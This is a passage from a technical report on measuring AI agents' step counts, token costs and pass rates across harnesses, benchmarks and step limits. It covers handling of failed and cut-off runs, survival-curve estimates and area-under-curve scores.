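tokens in total. The second part grows with the square of the number of steps. Liu and Han's measurements for GLM-5.3-Flash give typical values. In mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model only a command line, the first call has about 1,400 tokens and each step adds about 650. A run of 40 steps then reads about 560,000 tokens and a run of 80 steps about 2.2 million, nearly four times as many. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, the first call has about 17,000 tokens and each step adds about 940, so doubling the run from 40 to 80 steps roughly triples the total. Harnesses that summarise old history can slow this growth, and Claude Code did so in 8 of 45 runs.

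The bill doesn't have to grow as fast, because providers charge less for text the model has just processed. The provider of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 29% of the normal price for such text, and the provider of DeepSeek-V4-Flash charges 3%. As a result, a difference in cost can be larger or smaller than the difference in step count. GLM-5.3-Flash took 1.6 times as many steps in Claude Code as in OpenCode, an open-source harness, but cost 3.2 times as much. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 36% more steps in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code but cost only 4% more.

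Some harnesses also make several model calls within one step. GTA1 requests four plans at once, retries any that are invalid, and then uses another call to choose one. Agent S2 took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes to set up a restricted user account, while GTA1 took 54 steps and almost twice as long on the same task.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report the most extreme mismatch between step counts and token counts. They ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Average run length ranged only from 18 to 27 turns, but the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio is hard to believe because, with the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's total comes to about 750 tokens per turn, which would have to include the instructions and the whole history. The first call in mini-SWE-agent alone is about twice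 that size. Goose's counter probably leaves out most of the text that Goose resends each turn. Vats and Golev list token accounting among the possible causes.

### Two leading scores, 33 steps and 160

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a coding benchmark, is the clearest recent case of models with similar scores and very different step counts. It tested seven models on 100 tasks, with five runs per task, between 1 and 10 October 2026. Engineers wrote the tasks for codebases they knew, which span 87 open-source projects and 11 programming languages. The median instruction has 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The tasks were selected to be hard for current models.

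The score gives partial credit, based mostly on automatic checks. Failing a check that the task's author marked as essential caps the score, and breaking certain rules, such as the one against editing the project's own tests, reduces it to zero. Unlike in the Berlin example, an agent gets no credit for leaving the starting state alone, because a task could enter the benchmark only if its graders scored the untouched code at zero.

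Vrdoljak and colleagues count each model turn as a step and set a limit of 1,000. They excluded and reran the few runs that hit a limit. The steps-per-pass figures in the table are this report's own calculations, based on the mean number of steps and the share of runs with full credit.

| Model | Score | Median steps (middle half of runs) | Median time, minutes | Runs with full credit | Steps per pass |
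|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 160 (128–205) | 80 | 26.6% | 640 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 33 (26–44) | 36 | 23.4% | 160 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | 127 (94–166) | 56 | 8.6% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0 | 166 (127–217) | 40 | 3.8% | 4,700 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5 | 137 (103–178) | 100 | 1.0% | 15,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5 | 160 (114–199) | 51 | 3.0% | 5,400 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2 | 73 (55–93) | 69 | 1.0% | 8,000 |

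Astra scored almost as well as Opus with about a fifth of the steps. Opus's 3.6-point lead is not statistically significant, as its 95% interval runs from 1.4 points in Astra's favour to 9.7 in Opus's. Opus scored higher on 53 tasks and Astra on 41. Both beat the third-placed model, Claude Fable 5.1, by at least 17 points, a gap far too large to attribute to chance.

Astra is the more consistent of the two leaders. It earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks, against nine for Opus, and its scores on the same task varied less, with an average standard deviation of 7.3 points against 13.6. But Opus earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, against 36 for Astra, and would score 80.9 to Astra's 71.4 if only the best of the five runs counted. Opus is therefore the better choice for someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, while Astra is safer for a single attempt.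 Astra also needs about a quarter as many steps per pass.

Across the seven models, the number of steps predicts the score poorly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Opus both have a median of 160 steps, but DeepSeek's score is less than half of Opus's. Grok 4.6 has the second-shortest runs and the lowest score. The correlation between steps and score is also weak within each model's runs, between −0.15 and +0.17, so steps account for at most about 3% of the variation in score.

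Extra steps may still help. Hard tasks tend to produce long runs and low scores, while more work on a given task may raise its score. These two effects could cancel out in a single correlation across all 100 tasks. Comparing each model's five runs on the same task would separate the two effects better, although five runs are few.

The models rank differently again by time. Gemini took five times as many steps as Astra but only four more minutes. Dividing the median time by the median number of steps gives about 65 seconds per step for Astra, 57 for Grok, 30 for Opus and 14 for Gemini. Astra evidently does much more in each step, or waits longer for each answer. Part of the difference may come from something other than the models, since the times include grading and depend on how busy each provider's servers were.

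The benchmark also has no reference step count, because its reference solutions are finished code changes with no record of the steps an engineer took to make them. Astra's runs are short compared with the other models' runs, but we can't tell how close 33 turns is to the number the work requires.

### How much of the gap comes from the setup

Vrdoljak and colleagues gave each model the kind of tools its developer uses. The Claude models had a command line and a tool that replaces text in a file. Astra had a command line that accepted patches, and one patch can change several places at once. Gemini had seven tools, including separate ones for reading and searching. The reasoning setting was "max" for Astra and the two Claude models, "high" for Gemini and "xhigh" for the other three. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that these differences in tools and settings could explain part of a gap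 between models.

Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had the same six tools and the same reasoning label, "xhigh", but their medians were 137, 160 and 73 steps. So models can differ by a factor of about 2.2 under nearly the same conditions. Opus and Astra differ by a factor of 4.8.

Liu and Han changed the harness while keeping the model the same. They used the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that annotators had rated hardest. The first two rows of the table give mean steps per task, and the Qwen rows give medians.

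| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 88 | 80 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 104 | 141 | 88 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, thinking on | 103.5 | 106.5 | 56 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, thinking off | 126 | 98 | 78.5 |

The choice of harness changed the number of steps by a factor of up to 1.9. OpenCode had the shortest runs in every row, while Claude Code had the longest in two rows and mini-SWE-agent in the other two. Turning off thinking, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, made runs 40% longer in OpenCode and 22% longer in Claude Code, but 8% shorter in mini-SWE-agent. A tester therefore can't correct for the harness or the thinking setting with a fixed factor.

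Taking tools away had less effect. Claude Opus 5 took 34, 32 and 39 steps per task in three identical runs in Claude Code. Without the file-editing tools it took 31 and 28, and without the command line it took 26. It passed between 34 and 37 of the 45 tasks in every run. GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash took more than twice as many steps as Opus 5 on the same tasks in the same harness.

These results allow a rough estimate of how much the setup contributes to the gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra. If the largest harness effect, 1.9, and the largest effect of thinking, 1.4, both favoured Astra, together they would account for a factor of about 2.7, leaving a factor of about 1.8 to the model. These numbers come from other models and tasks, and Astra's patches may save more turns than any difference between these three harnesses. Still, the setup seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

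Even so, short runs aren't a fixed trait of Astra. In the *CLASHarness* tests, it had the longest runs of any model.

The setup could also affect the scores, and the evidence is mixed. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 88% of the variation in ability on a benchmark of command-line tasks to the model, 8% to the harness and 4% to particular pairings. It covers 55 models, and such a wide range makes the model's share larger. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks and found that the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes. The model explained only 2.7%, partly because most of these combinations passed well over 90% of the tasks. Still, one model, Inkling, scored 7.5 points lower in its worst harness than in its best. Liu and Han found that no harness was consistently better, but OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent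 by 14 with another.

Other comparisons show larger effects. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models on questions for general assistants and found that changing only the harness could shift a model's accuracy by as much as 28 points. His three harnesses differ more than the coding products do, since one has separate planning, acting and rating agents. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro in two harnesses. These effects all exceed the 3.6-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra, so a shared harness could easily reverse their order.

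A controlled comparison of models would give each one the same tasks, instructions, tools, time limit, treatment of old history and number of actions allowed per turn. *MedicalHarness* (2026) instead changes only the harness and keeps the tasks, model version, serving software, context window (how much text the model can read at once), deadline and random seeds the same.

Reasoning effort is harder to equalise, because "max" at one company may not mean the same amount of reasoning as "max" at another. A tester could run each model at several settings and compare the results at equal cost. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to vary the reasoning effort and to rerun all seven models in a shared harness with a single tool. They should also report tool calls and tokens alongside turns, to show whether Astra does less work overall or does more in each turn.

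Each setup also needs at least one rerun. When Liu and Han repeated a run without changing anything, the outcome typically changed on 13% of the 45 hard tasks, the same share as when they changed the harness.

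## Which runs enter the average step count

Two studies that count steps in the same unit can still publish averages that aren't comparable if they average over different runs. A test produces passes, failures in which the agent stopped on its own, and runs that a limit cut off. Leaving out any of these groups can change which agent looks more efficient.

### Three averages

Suppose a weak agent and a strong agent each attempt ten easy tasks and ten hard ones, with a limit of 25 steps per task. Both solve every easy task in 5 steps. The strong agent also solves every hard task in 20 steps, while the weak agent solves none. The table shows two versions of the weak agent, one with short failed runs and one with long ones.

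| Average steps over | Weak agent, gives up on hard tasks after 3 steps | Weak agent, continues to the limit | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 4 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Passed runs | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Tasks that both agents passed | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging steps over passing runs makes the strong agent look wasteful, at 12.5 steps against the weak agent's 5, only because the strong agent also solves tasks that the weak agent can't. On the easy tasks, both agents take the same number of steps.

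The average over all runs reflects how many steps the whole test took, but it depends heavily on how long the failed runs last. The weak agent averages 4 steps in one version and 15 in the other, although it solves the same tasks in the same way in both. *EMPIRIC* (2026), which tests agents that plan for robots, reports this average with a warning that a low mean alone does not show efficiency, because failed runs can end early.

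Comparing agents only on tasks that all of them passed removes both problems, but leaves few tasks, most of them easy. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 19 coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and only 29 tasks were solved by every agent. A tester can keep more tasks by comparing agents two at a time.

In *AppSim-Bench*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how misleading an average over passed runs can be. They ran 19 agents on 557 tasks in simulated phone apps, with a limit of 50 steps. For each passed run, they divided the agent's number of actions by the number a person needed, then averaged the ratios. This "action overhead" partly corrects for the way solving long tasks raises an agent's average. The last column of the table can be calculated from the pass rate and the average over all runs.

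| Agent | Pass rate | Actions per run, all runs | Action overhead, passed runs | Runs that hit the limit | Actions per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.3% | 14.0 | 1.98 | 33 | 28 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 22.6% | 24.8 | 1.67 | 226 | 109 |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 10.1% | 24.8 | 1.71 | 242 | 247 |

UI-TARS and AgentCPM-GUI, two models trained specifically to operate screens, look more efficient than Opus when only passed runs are counted. With failed runs included, AgentCPM-GUI used almost nine times as many actions per pass as Opus. AgentCPM-GUI passed none of the 135 longest tasks, while Opus passed 28% of them.

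Failed runs can also account for most of the difference in average step count between models. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained web-browsing models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The larger models passed more tasks and took fewer steps on average, and the main text concludes that more successful models tend to be more efficient. An appendix instead attributes the smaller models' higher averages mostly to their more frequent failures, many of which ran to the 100-step limit. On examples that all three sizes solved, the successful runs had nearly the same spread of lengths, apart from a small gap for the smallest model on one benchmark.

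The appendix gives more convincing evidence of how efficiently each model works when it succeeds, but the main text's average is still relevant to someone who pays for the failures. The close match may also be particular to these three models, because they all learned from the same demonstrations, which Awadallah and colleagues had filtered to remove inefficient runs. Models from different companies could differ much more on the tasks they share.

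### Passed runs against failed runs

Failed runs are usually longer than passing ones. In *ReCast* (2026), a collection of 2,540 agent runs, failed runs averaged 25.9 steps and passing runs averaged 17.2. GPT-4o had the largest gap, with averages of 32.0 steps for failed runs and 18.5 for passing runs.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, found the same pattern in three of four sets of tasks:

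| Tasks | Steps, passed runs | Steps, failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several articles) | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 4.0 | 7.8 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| BFCL (tool use over several rounds) | 11.5 | 9.6 |

Fan and colleagues attribute the exception to BFCL's stopping rule. The software ends a round as soon as the model replies without calling a tool, so a failing agent has less chance to keep trying. A test's rules can therefore determine whether failed runs are longer or shorter than passing ones.

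In the Fara-1.5 tests, agents that answered almost immediately were often wrong. The pass rate peaked at a small number of steps, then declined as runs got longer.

*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which longer runs passed more often. It tested seven models on 146 problems in spatial biology, which measures where in a tissue particular genes are active. Each model attempted each problem three times, with a limit of 100 steps. The table gives pass rates by run length for two of the models, with the number of runs in brackets.

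| Model | 1 step | 2–3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.0% (154) | 45.9% (157) | 47.9% (73) | 50.0% (42) |
| Grok-4 | 28.5% (130) | 30.5% (95) | 30.9% (55) | 27.0% (63) |

Workman and colleagues conclude that Opus explores productively, while Grok-4 mostly retries. Most of the rise in Opus's pass rate is between runs of one step and runs of two or three. The differences among longer runs are well within the margin of error. The mix of tasks may also vary with run length, since Opus passed 22% of the quality-control problems and 62% of the normalisation problems. If it tended to answer quality-control problems in one step, its pass rate would rise with run length even if extra steps didn't help.

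Grok-4's flat pass rate may be due to missing runs. Its row includes only 343 of its 438 runs but all 100 passes, so the 95 missing runs must all be failures. The row lists 63 runs of at least six steps, but in another table in the paper, the share is 23.9%, or about 105 runs. Counting the 42 or so extra runs as failures would lower the pass rate for long runs to about 16%, clearly below the rate for shorter ones.

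The published step averages apparently leave out at least some of the runs that hit the 100-step limit. All 119 of those runs were by Grok-4 or Grok-4.1, and all of them failed. They alone add up to 11,900 steps, but each model's published average is just under ten, which implies about 8,700 steps across all 876 of the two models' runs. With all 119 included, the combined average would be at least 14.

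### Why harder tasks confuse the comparison

None of these patterns shows that extra steps cause success or failure. As with the correlations in ExpertCrowd-SWE, task difficulty can affect both the length of a run and its outcome, and it can even reverse a comparison. In a hypothetical example, one agent attempts an easy task and a hard task ten times each:

| | Passed runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
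| Easy task | 8 runs of 6 steps | 2 runs of 4 steps |
| Hard task | 2 runs of 22 steps | 8 runs of 20 steps |
| Average steps | 9.2 | 16.8 |

On each task, the passing runs are two steps longer than the failing runs. Pooling the tasks makes the failing runs look much longer, because most of them come from the hard task.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found this kind of reversal in 9,374 real runs. Failed runs tended to be longer than passing ones when they compared the same agent's runs across tasks, but shorter when they compared different agents on the same task. The second comparison doesn't control for the agent, and agents that do more checking may also have better models. On one Django task, with the same harness, Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps, made one edit, tested it and passed, while GPT-4 took 36 steps, produced 28 syntax errors and failed.

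Comparing repeated runs by one agent on one task rules out differences between agents and between tasks. It still can't fully establish whether a run's length affects its chance of passing, because an agent that happens to open the right file first may both finish sooner and be more likely to pass.

Stopping early can also raise a weak agent's share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues had people label each of 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or incorrect. After a mistake, every later step that depended on it also counted as incorrect until the agent fixed the problem. Suppose two agents make their first mistake at step 4. One stops there, with three of its four steps correct, or 75%. The other takes eight more steps that depend on the mistake, never corrects it, and gets 25%. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models that produced the runs, had the lowest pass rate but a relatively high share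 of correct steps. Fan and colleagues attributed this to its tendency to end difficult tasks early.

### Runs that a limit cuts off

When a limit ends a run, the tester knows how many steps the agent took but not how many it would have needed. Statisticians call such a run censored. In the phone-app tests, 2,036 of 10,583 runs reached the 50-step limit, and only nine of those passed. Feng and colleagues also found that in 83% of the runs that reached the limit, the agent repeated the same action at least three times in a row, so many of these agents were probably stuck.

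But the nine passes reflect only the state of the apps at the cutoff, not how many of the other runs would have succeeded with more steps. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates coding runs' chances of passing by restarting them from intermediate points and letting the agent continue. In one set of 60 runs, 44 had hit the step limit. Nine of the 60 still had some chance of passing until the last step, when the agent either submitted its work or ran out of steps. The tasks in this set had pass rates between 25% and 75%, so recoverable runs are probably rarer on very hard tasks.

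A tester can count a cut-off run as a failure at the limit, drop it, or treat it as censored. Suppose ten runs each have a limit of 20 steps. Two pass at step 5, two at step 10 and one at step 15. A server fault ends two runs at step 8, and the other three are still going at step 20.

| Treatment of the five cut-off runs | Estimated share that pass within 20 steps | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures at step 20 | 50% | 14.5 |
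| Drop | 100% | 9 |
| Treat as censored | 60% | 13.7 |

Dropping the unfinished runs gives the worst answer, because only the quick successes remain. If the question is what the agent can do within 20 steps, the three runs that used all 20 should count as failures. Counting the two runs that the server fault interrupted as failures is unfair, because the agent never got its remaining 12 steps.

The third treatment uses a survival curve, which estimates the share of runs that have not yet passed after each step. If $n_j$ runs are still going just before step $j$ and $d_j$ of them pass at that step, the estimate after step $k$ is

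$$S(k) = \prod_{j \le k}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

This is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical research. For the ten runs, it works as follows:

| Step | Still going | Pass | Cut off | Share not yet passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.80 × 4/6 = 0.53 |
| 15 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.53 × 3/4 = 0.40 |
| 20 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.40 |

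The calculation includes the two interrupted runs up to step 8 and excludes them after that. The average of 13.7 steps is the area under the curve up to step 20, known as the restricted mean. It caps every run at 20 steps, so it doesn't estimate how long the unfinished runs would have taken to complete.

If every run has the same step limit and nothing else interrupts it, the curve gives no more information than a count of the runs that passed by each step. The curve is useful when outside causes, such as server faults, end runs at different steps.

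A run in which the agent stops on its own and fails is not censored, because it can never pass. If the two runs at step 8 had ended with the agent wrongly reporting success, the correct pass rate would be 50%, and treating those runs as censored would raise the estimate to 60%. *EMPIRIC* correctly keeps such failures in the denominator by dividing the number of runs that succeed within a given number of steps by the total number of runs.

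The calculation is simpler when the event of interest is a failure. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or take the smaller reward, which ended the run. In more than four fifths of the 84,540 runs, the agent waited through all 20 steps, and Bogdanov and colleagues treated these runs as censored at step 20. The restricted mean was 16.5 steps.

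### When a cutoff is informative

A survival curve is based on the assumption that interrupted runs would otherwise have gone like the ones that continued. If this is false because the reason for stopping a run is connected to how the run was going, the censoring is called informative.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) explains which kinds of cutoff meet this assumption. A step limit set in advance meets it for any given task, because the limit doesn't depend on the agent's progress, but a monitor that stops runs when they appear to be failing violates it. Stops caused by malformed output probably violate it too, since an agent in difficulty may produce more malformed output.

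In Raghu and colleagues' test on WebShop, a simulated online shop, 163 of 500 runs finished, 145 hit the step limit and 192 ended with malformed output. The finished runs averaged 9.9 steps and the runs at the limit averaged 30.0. Together they averaged about 19.4 steps, nearly double the figure for finished runs alone. Raghu and colleagues excluded the 192 runs with malformed output because that kind of censoring is informative. This is reasonable for their method, but it doesn't remove the bias. If hard tasks led to more malformed output, the remaining 308 runs come from easier tasks, on average, than the full set.

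### Excluded runs in ExpertCrowd-SWE

Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded runs that reached either 1,000 steps or a cap on output tokens. This removed 27 runs by Claude Opus 5.5, 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash and two by Grok 4.6. The published scores therefore measure how well these models do when they finish within the limits.

The exclusions probably raised the scores. Opus has 500 scored runs, including replacements for 27 excluded runs. If the excluded runs had been counted as zeros instead of being replaced, and the replacements were typical, Opus's score would fall from 67.3 to about 63.7, level with GPT-6 Astra, which had no such exclusions. This is close to a worst case, because unfinished code can still earn partial credit. If the excluded runs had earned half of Opus's usual score, it would have lost about 1.8 points.

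On the same assumption, Gemini's score would fall from 40.0 to about 36, and its lead over Qwen 3.8 Max would shrink from 6.5 points to about two. Gemini has no valid run on one task, so its average covers only 99 tasks. If it kept reaching a limit on the missing task, leaving it out probably raised the score too.

Vrdoljak and colleagues don't report which limit each run reached, so including the excluded runs could raise or lower the mean step counts. If all 27 excluded Opus runs had taken 1,000 steps, Opus's mean would rise from 171 to about 216. If they had all exceeded the token limit within the first few steps, the mean would fall to about 162. Most of them seem more likely to have reached the token limit, since three quarters of Opus's scored runs took no more than 205 steps.

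Someone who reran failed attempts in the same way would also use steps on the discarded attempts. Opus's figure of about 640 steps per pass excludes those steps, and could be as high as 850 with them included. Publishing the step count, partial credit and type of limit for each excluded run would settle most of these questions.

Treating the excluded runs as censored wouldn't fully solve the problem. A token limit is more likely to stop runs where the model writes a lot, and the model may write more when a task is going badly. The censoring would then be informative even among runs of the same task.

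### Mixed difficulty and the success rate per step

Survival data also give a success rate for each step, which is the share of runs still going that pass at that step. This rate can fall as runs get longer even when no individual run becomes less likely to succeed, so a falling rate alone does not show that agents perform worse as a run goes on.

Suppose an agent starts 100 runs on easy tasks, with a 50% chance of passing at every step, and 100 on hard tasks, with a 10% chance at every step. The expected numbers, rounded to whole runs, are:

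| Step | Easy runs still going | Hard runs still going | Passes | Pooled success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 30% |
| 2 | 50 | 90 | 34 | 24% |
| 3 | 25 | 81 | 21 | 19% |
| 4 | 13 | 73 | 14 | 16% |

Runs on easy tasks finish first, so hard tasks make up a growing share of the remaining runs. The pooled rate approaches 10%, although neither group's chance changes.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, analyses the same effect for failures. Earlier researchers had plotted agents' success against the time a person needs for each task and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao proves that the same kind of curve can appear when the failure rate is constant within each task but differs between tasks. In one simulation with constant rates, a standard fit gave a shape parameter of 0.53. A value of 1 means a constant failure rate,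 and a lower value means a falling one.

Repeating each task helps separate the two explanations. If every task has a 50% chance of success, two runs of the same task will both pass 25% of the time. If half the tasks always succeed and the other half never do, both runs will pass 50% of the time, although the overall pass rate is 50% in either case. Agreement between repeated runs therefore shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

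The average step count can't show whether the early part of a long task is as easy as a short task with the same content. Zhao tested this with a chain of simple calculations, counting each calculation as a step rather than each turn with an environment. When the model Qwen3-8B had to do 24 calculations, it got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When it had to do 48, starting with the same 24, it got those 24 right in only 573 of 800. In this test, success rates from short tasks would have overestimated success on the opening steps of longer ones.

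## How success grows as the step limit rises

Every pass rate depends on a step limit. Agent A solves half of its tasks in 5 steps each, and Agent B solves 70% in 15 steps each. Under any limit from 5 to 14 steps, A therefore wins by 50% to zero. From 15 steps upwards, B wins by 70% to 50%. A test that reports one pass rate at one limit gives a single point on a curve. If each task has one run, and $s_i$ is the step at which run $i$ reaches task closure, the curve is

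$$P(t) = \frac{\text{number of runs with } s_i \le t}{N},$$

the share of tasks solved within $t$ steps.

The slope, $P(t+1) - P(t)$, is the additional share of tasks the agent passes when the limit rises by one step. Where the curve is flat, the extra steps go into runs that don't finish. The slope is a share of all runs, including those that have already ended, so it tends to fall as fewer runs remain. ClawForge's published pass rates give only the point at 25 steps, so we can't tell from them whether the long runs of Claude Opus 4.6 were still producing passes near the limit.

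### The area under the curve

*TIDE* (2026) condenses the curve into one number, which it calls Area Under Variation. With a horizon of $T$ steps, the last step that the measure counts, the formula is

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{P(t)+P(t+1)}{2}.$$

This is the average height of the curve up to the horizon. A task solved at step $s$ adds nothing before that step, half a unit during it, and a full unit for each of the remaining $T-s$ steps. Adding up all the solved tasks gives a simpler form,

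$$\text{area} = P(T)\times\frac{T-\bar{s}+0.5}{T},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean number of steps in the passing runs. So the area combines just two quantities, the pass rate and the average length of a success. Failed runs add nothing, whether they stop after two steps or continue to the horizon, and the measure can't tell an early stop from endless reading.

On AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores with 140 tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7%, but the areas under their success curves were 0.590 and 0.629. The areas were computed up to a limit of 60 steps. If the pass rates were also measured at that limit, the difference in area means that DeepSeek took about 17 steps per solved task and Gemini about 14.

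Two models can also have equal areas but very different pass rates. On the same tasks, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.7% and GLM-4-32B solved 37.9%, but both had an area of 0.290. gpt-oss-120b solved 18 more tasks but took about 26 steps per success, compared with about 15 for GLM-4-32B.

The choice of horizon can change which agent scores higher. The table shows the formula's results for Agents A and B, assuming that neither solves any more tasks after step 25.

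| Horizon | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 0.5 × 10.5/15 = 0.35 | 0.7 × 0.5/15 = 0.023 |
| 25 steps | 0.5 × 20.5/25 = 0.41 | 0.7 × 10.5/25 = 0.294 |
| 100 steps | 0.5 × 95.5/100 = 0.478 | 0.7 × 85.5/100 = 0.599 |

The order reverses at a horizon of 40 steps. A short horizon favors agents that finish in fewer steps, and the area approaches the pass rate as the horizon grows.

*TIDE* sets its horizons where the curves of the tested agents flatten, which is 60 steps for AlfWorld and 15 for WebShop, the simulated shop. This choice can affect how agents compare. The curves for Agents A and B are flat from step 15, and a horizon of 15 would give B almost no credit. The effect is milder with real curves because they flatten gradually. On WebShop, gpt-oss-120b solved 26.2% of the tasks and the much smaller GLM-4-9B-Chat solved 16.4%, yet the smaller model had the larger area, 0.115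 against 0.111. Moving the horizon from 15 to 16 steps would put gpt-oss-120b ahead, even if neither model solved another task. Testers who publish an area should therefore publish the curve with it.

### Reruns at different limits

Some testers have directly measured success at several step limits by running the same tasks under each. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed figures. Its 1,600 tasks cover everyday work with spreadsheets, documents, email and calendars in seven languages. Its score, Constrained Task Success, is the share of tasks in which every check passes and every existing file outside the task's targets remains unchanged. The main results use a limit of 30 steps, and the last column below gives the share of runs that reached it.

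| Model | 10 steps | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | Runs reaching 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.4% | 47.1% | 49.2% | 49.6% | 49.5% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 36.2% | 38.6% | 39.4% | 39.5% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.6% | 31.5% | 34.6% | 35.8% | 36.0% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.2% | 21.0% | 24.1% | 25.6% | 26.0% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 13.4% | 13.7% | 52% |
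| EuroLLM 9B | 5.2% | 8.9% | 10.8% | 11.6% | 11.9% | 58% |

Raising the limit from 10 to 30 steps added between 5.6 and 13 points, while raising it from 30 to 50 added only 0.3 to 1.9. Comparing the later gains with the last column suggests that 20 more steps would turn only about two to six of every 100 runs that reached 30 steps into successes. EuroLLM had the highest share of runs at the limit, 58%, but gained only about one point, so a high share doesn't mean that the limit is too low. Ranaldi and colleagues attribute the small gains after 30 steps to agents that keep inspecting the same files and making unproductive edits.

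Three features of the test also help to flatten the curve. The reference solutions contain only 3.3 substantive actions on average, so 30 steps is generous even after allowing for switches between applications. The software ends a run after five identical actions in a row, and a higher limit can't help such a run. An agent that changes the wrong file must restore it exactly before the run can count as a success. The pass rate without this condition may have kept rising for longer, but Ranaldi and colleagues don't report it for each limit.

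*EpiBench* (2026), a test of research work with text and images, shows a similar pattern at lower limits. Success rose for all tested models when the limit went from 5 to 10 tool calls, but barely changed from 10 to 15. Failures caused by the limit also fell sharply with the first increase and only slightly with the second. The limit of 5 had evidently stopped agents that were still gathering useful evidence.

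In another test, accuracy was still rising at the highest limit. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had agents use files of older evidence to forecast scientific outcomes, such as which of four papers would collect the most citations, with limits of 15, 30 and 50 messages. Accuracy rose substantially with the limit for most of the 11 models. The Claude models gained most, the Gemini models started high and gained moderately, and the GPT models levelled off earlier. At the low limits, several models did no better with tools than when answering immediately without them, and some did worse. A tester who used only the lowest limit could have concluded that tools didn't help these models.

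Ye and colleagues also used another model to judge 1,759 logs and found that 28.7% of the runs had hit their limit. That model classified loops as the cause in more than half of these. So a test's average success rate can rise with the limit even if many runs would waste the extra messages, because other runs use them well.

Raising the limit can also change how models rank. The six models in WorldBench keep the same order at all five limits, but the order changed in *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), where four models searched the medical literature to answer clinical questions. When the software hid the published review containing the answer, the models ranked differently with a limit of 80 messages than with a limit of 40. The limit may not be the whole reason, because a software update between the two sets of runs also changed a setting that controls how randomly the models choose words,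 and each model attempted each of the 40 questions only once per limit.

### Budget used and score across models

Testers who haven't varied the limit sometimes compare how much of it different models use. *SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents images of a scene and had them reproduce its layout, camera position, shapes or motion in Blender, a 3D modelling program, within 30 to 80 steps depending on the task. Across eleven configurations of ten models, those that used a larger share of their allowed steps tended to have lower overall scores (rank correlation −0.68).

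This correlation doesn't mean that a lower limit would raise the models' scores. Nobody changed the limit, so the correlation only compares models, which differ in many other ways. A weak model may take more steps because it is struggling. Zhao's group call the result descriptive, not causal. The estimate is also imprecise. With eleven points, a standard 95% interval runs from roughly −0.9 to −0.1. The overall scores range only from 38.6 to 50.2, and each case was run once.

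The share of the budget a model uses is a poor guide to its score. Claude Opus 4.6 used 82.9% of its budget and scored 48.9, while GPT 5.4 at medium reasoning effort used 32.8% and scored 48.7. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro had the highest score, 50.2, and used 34.3%.

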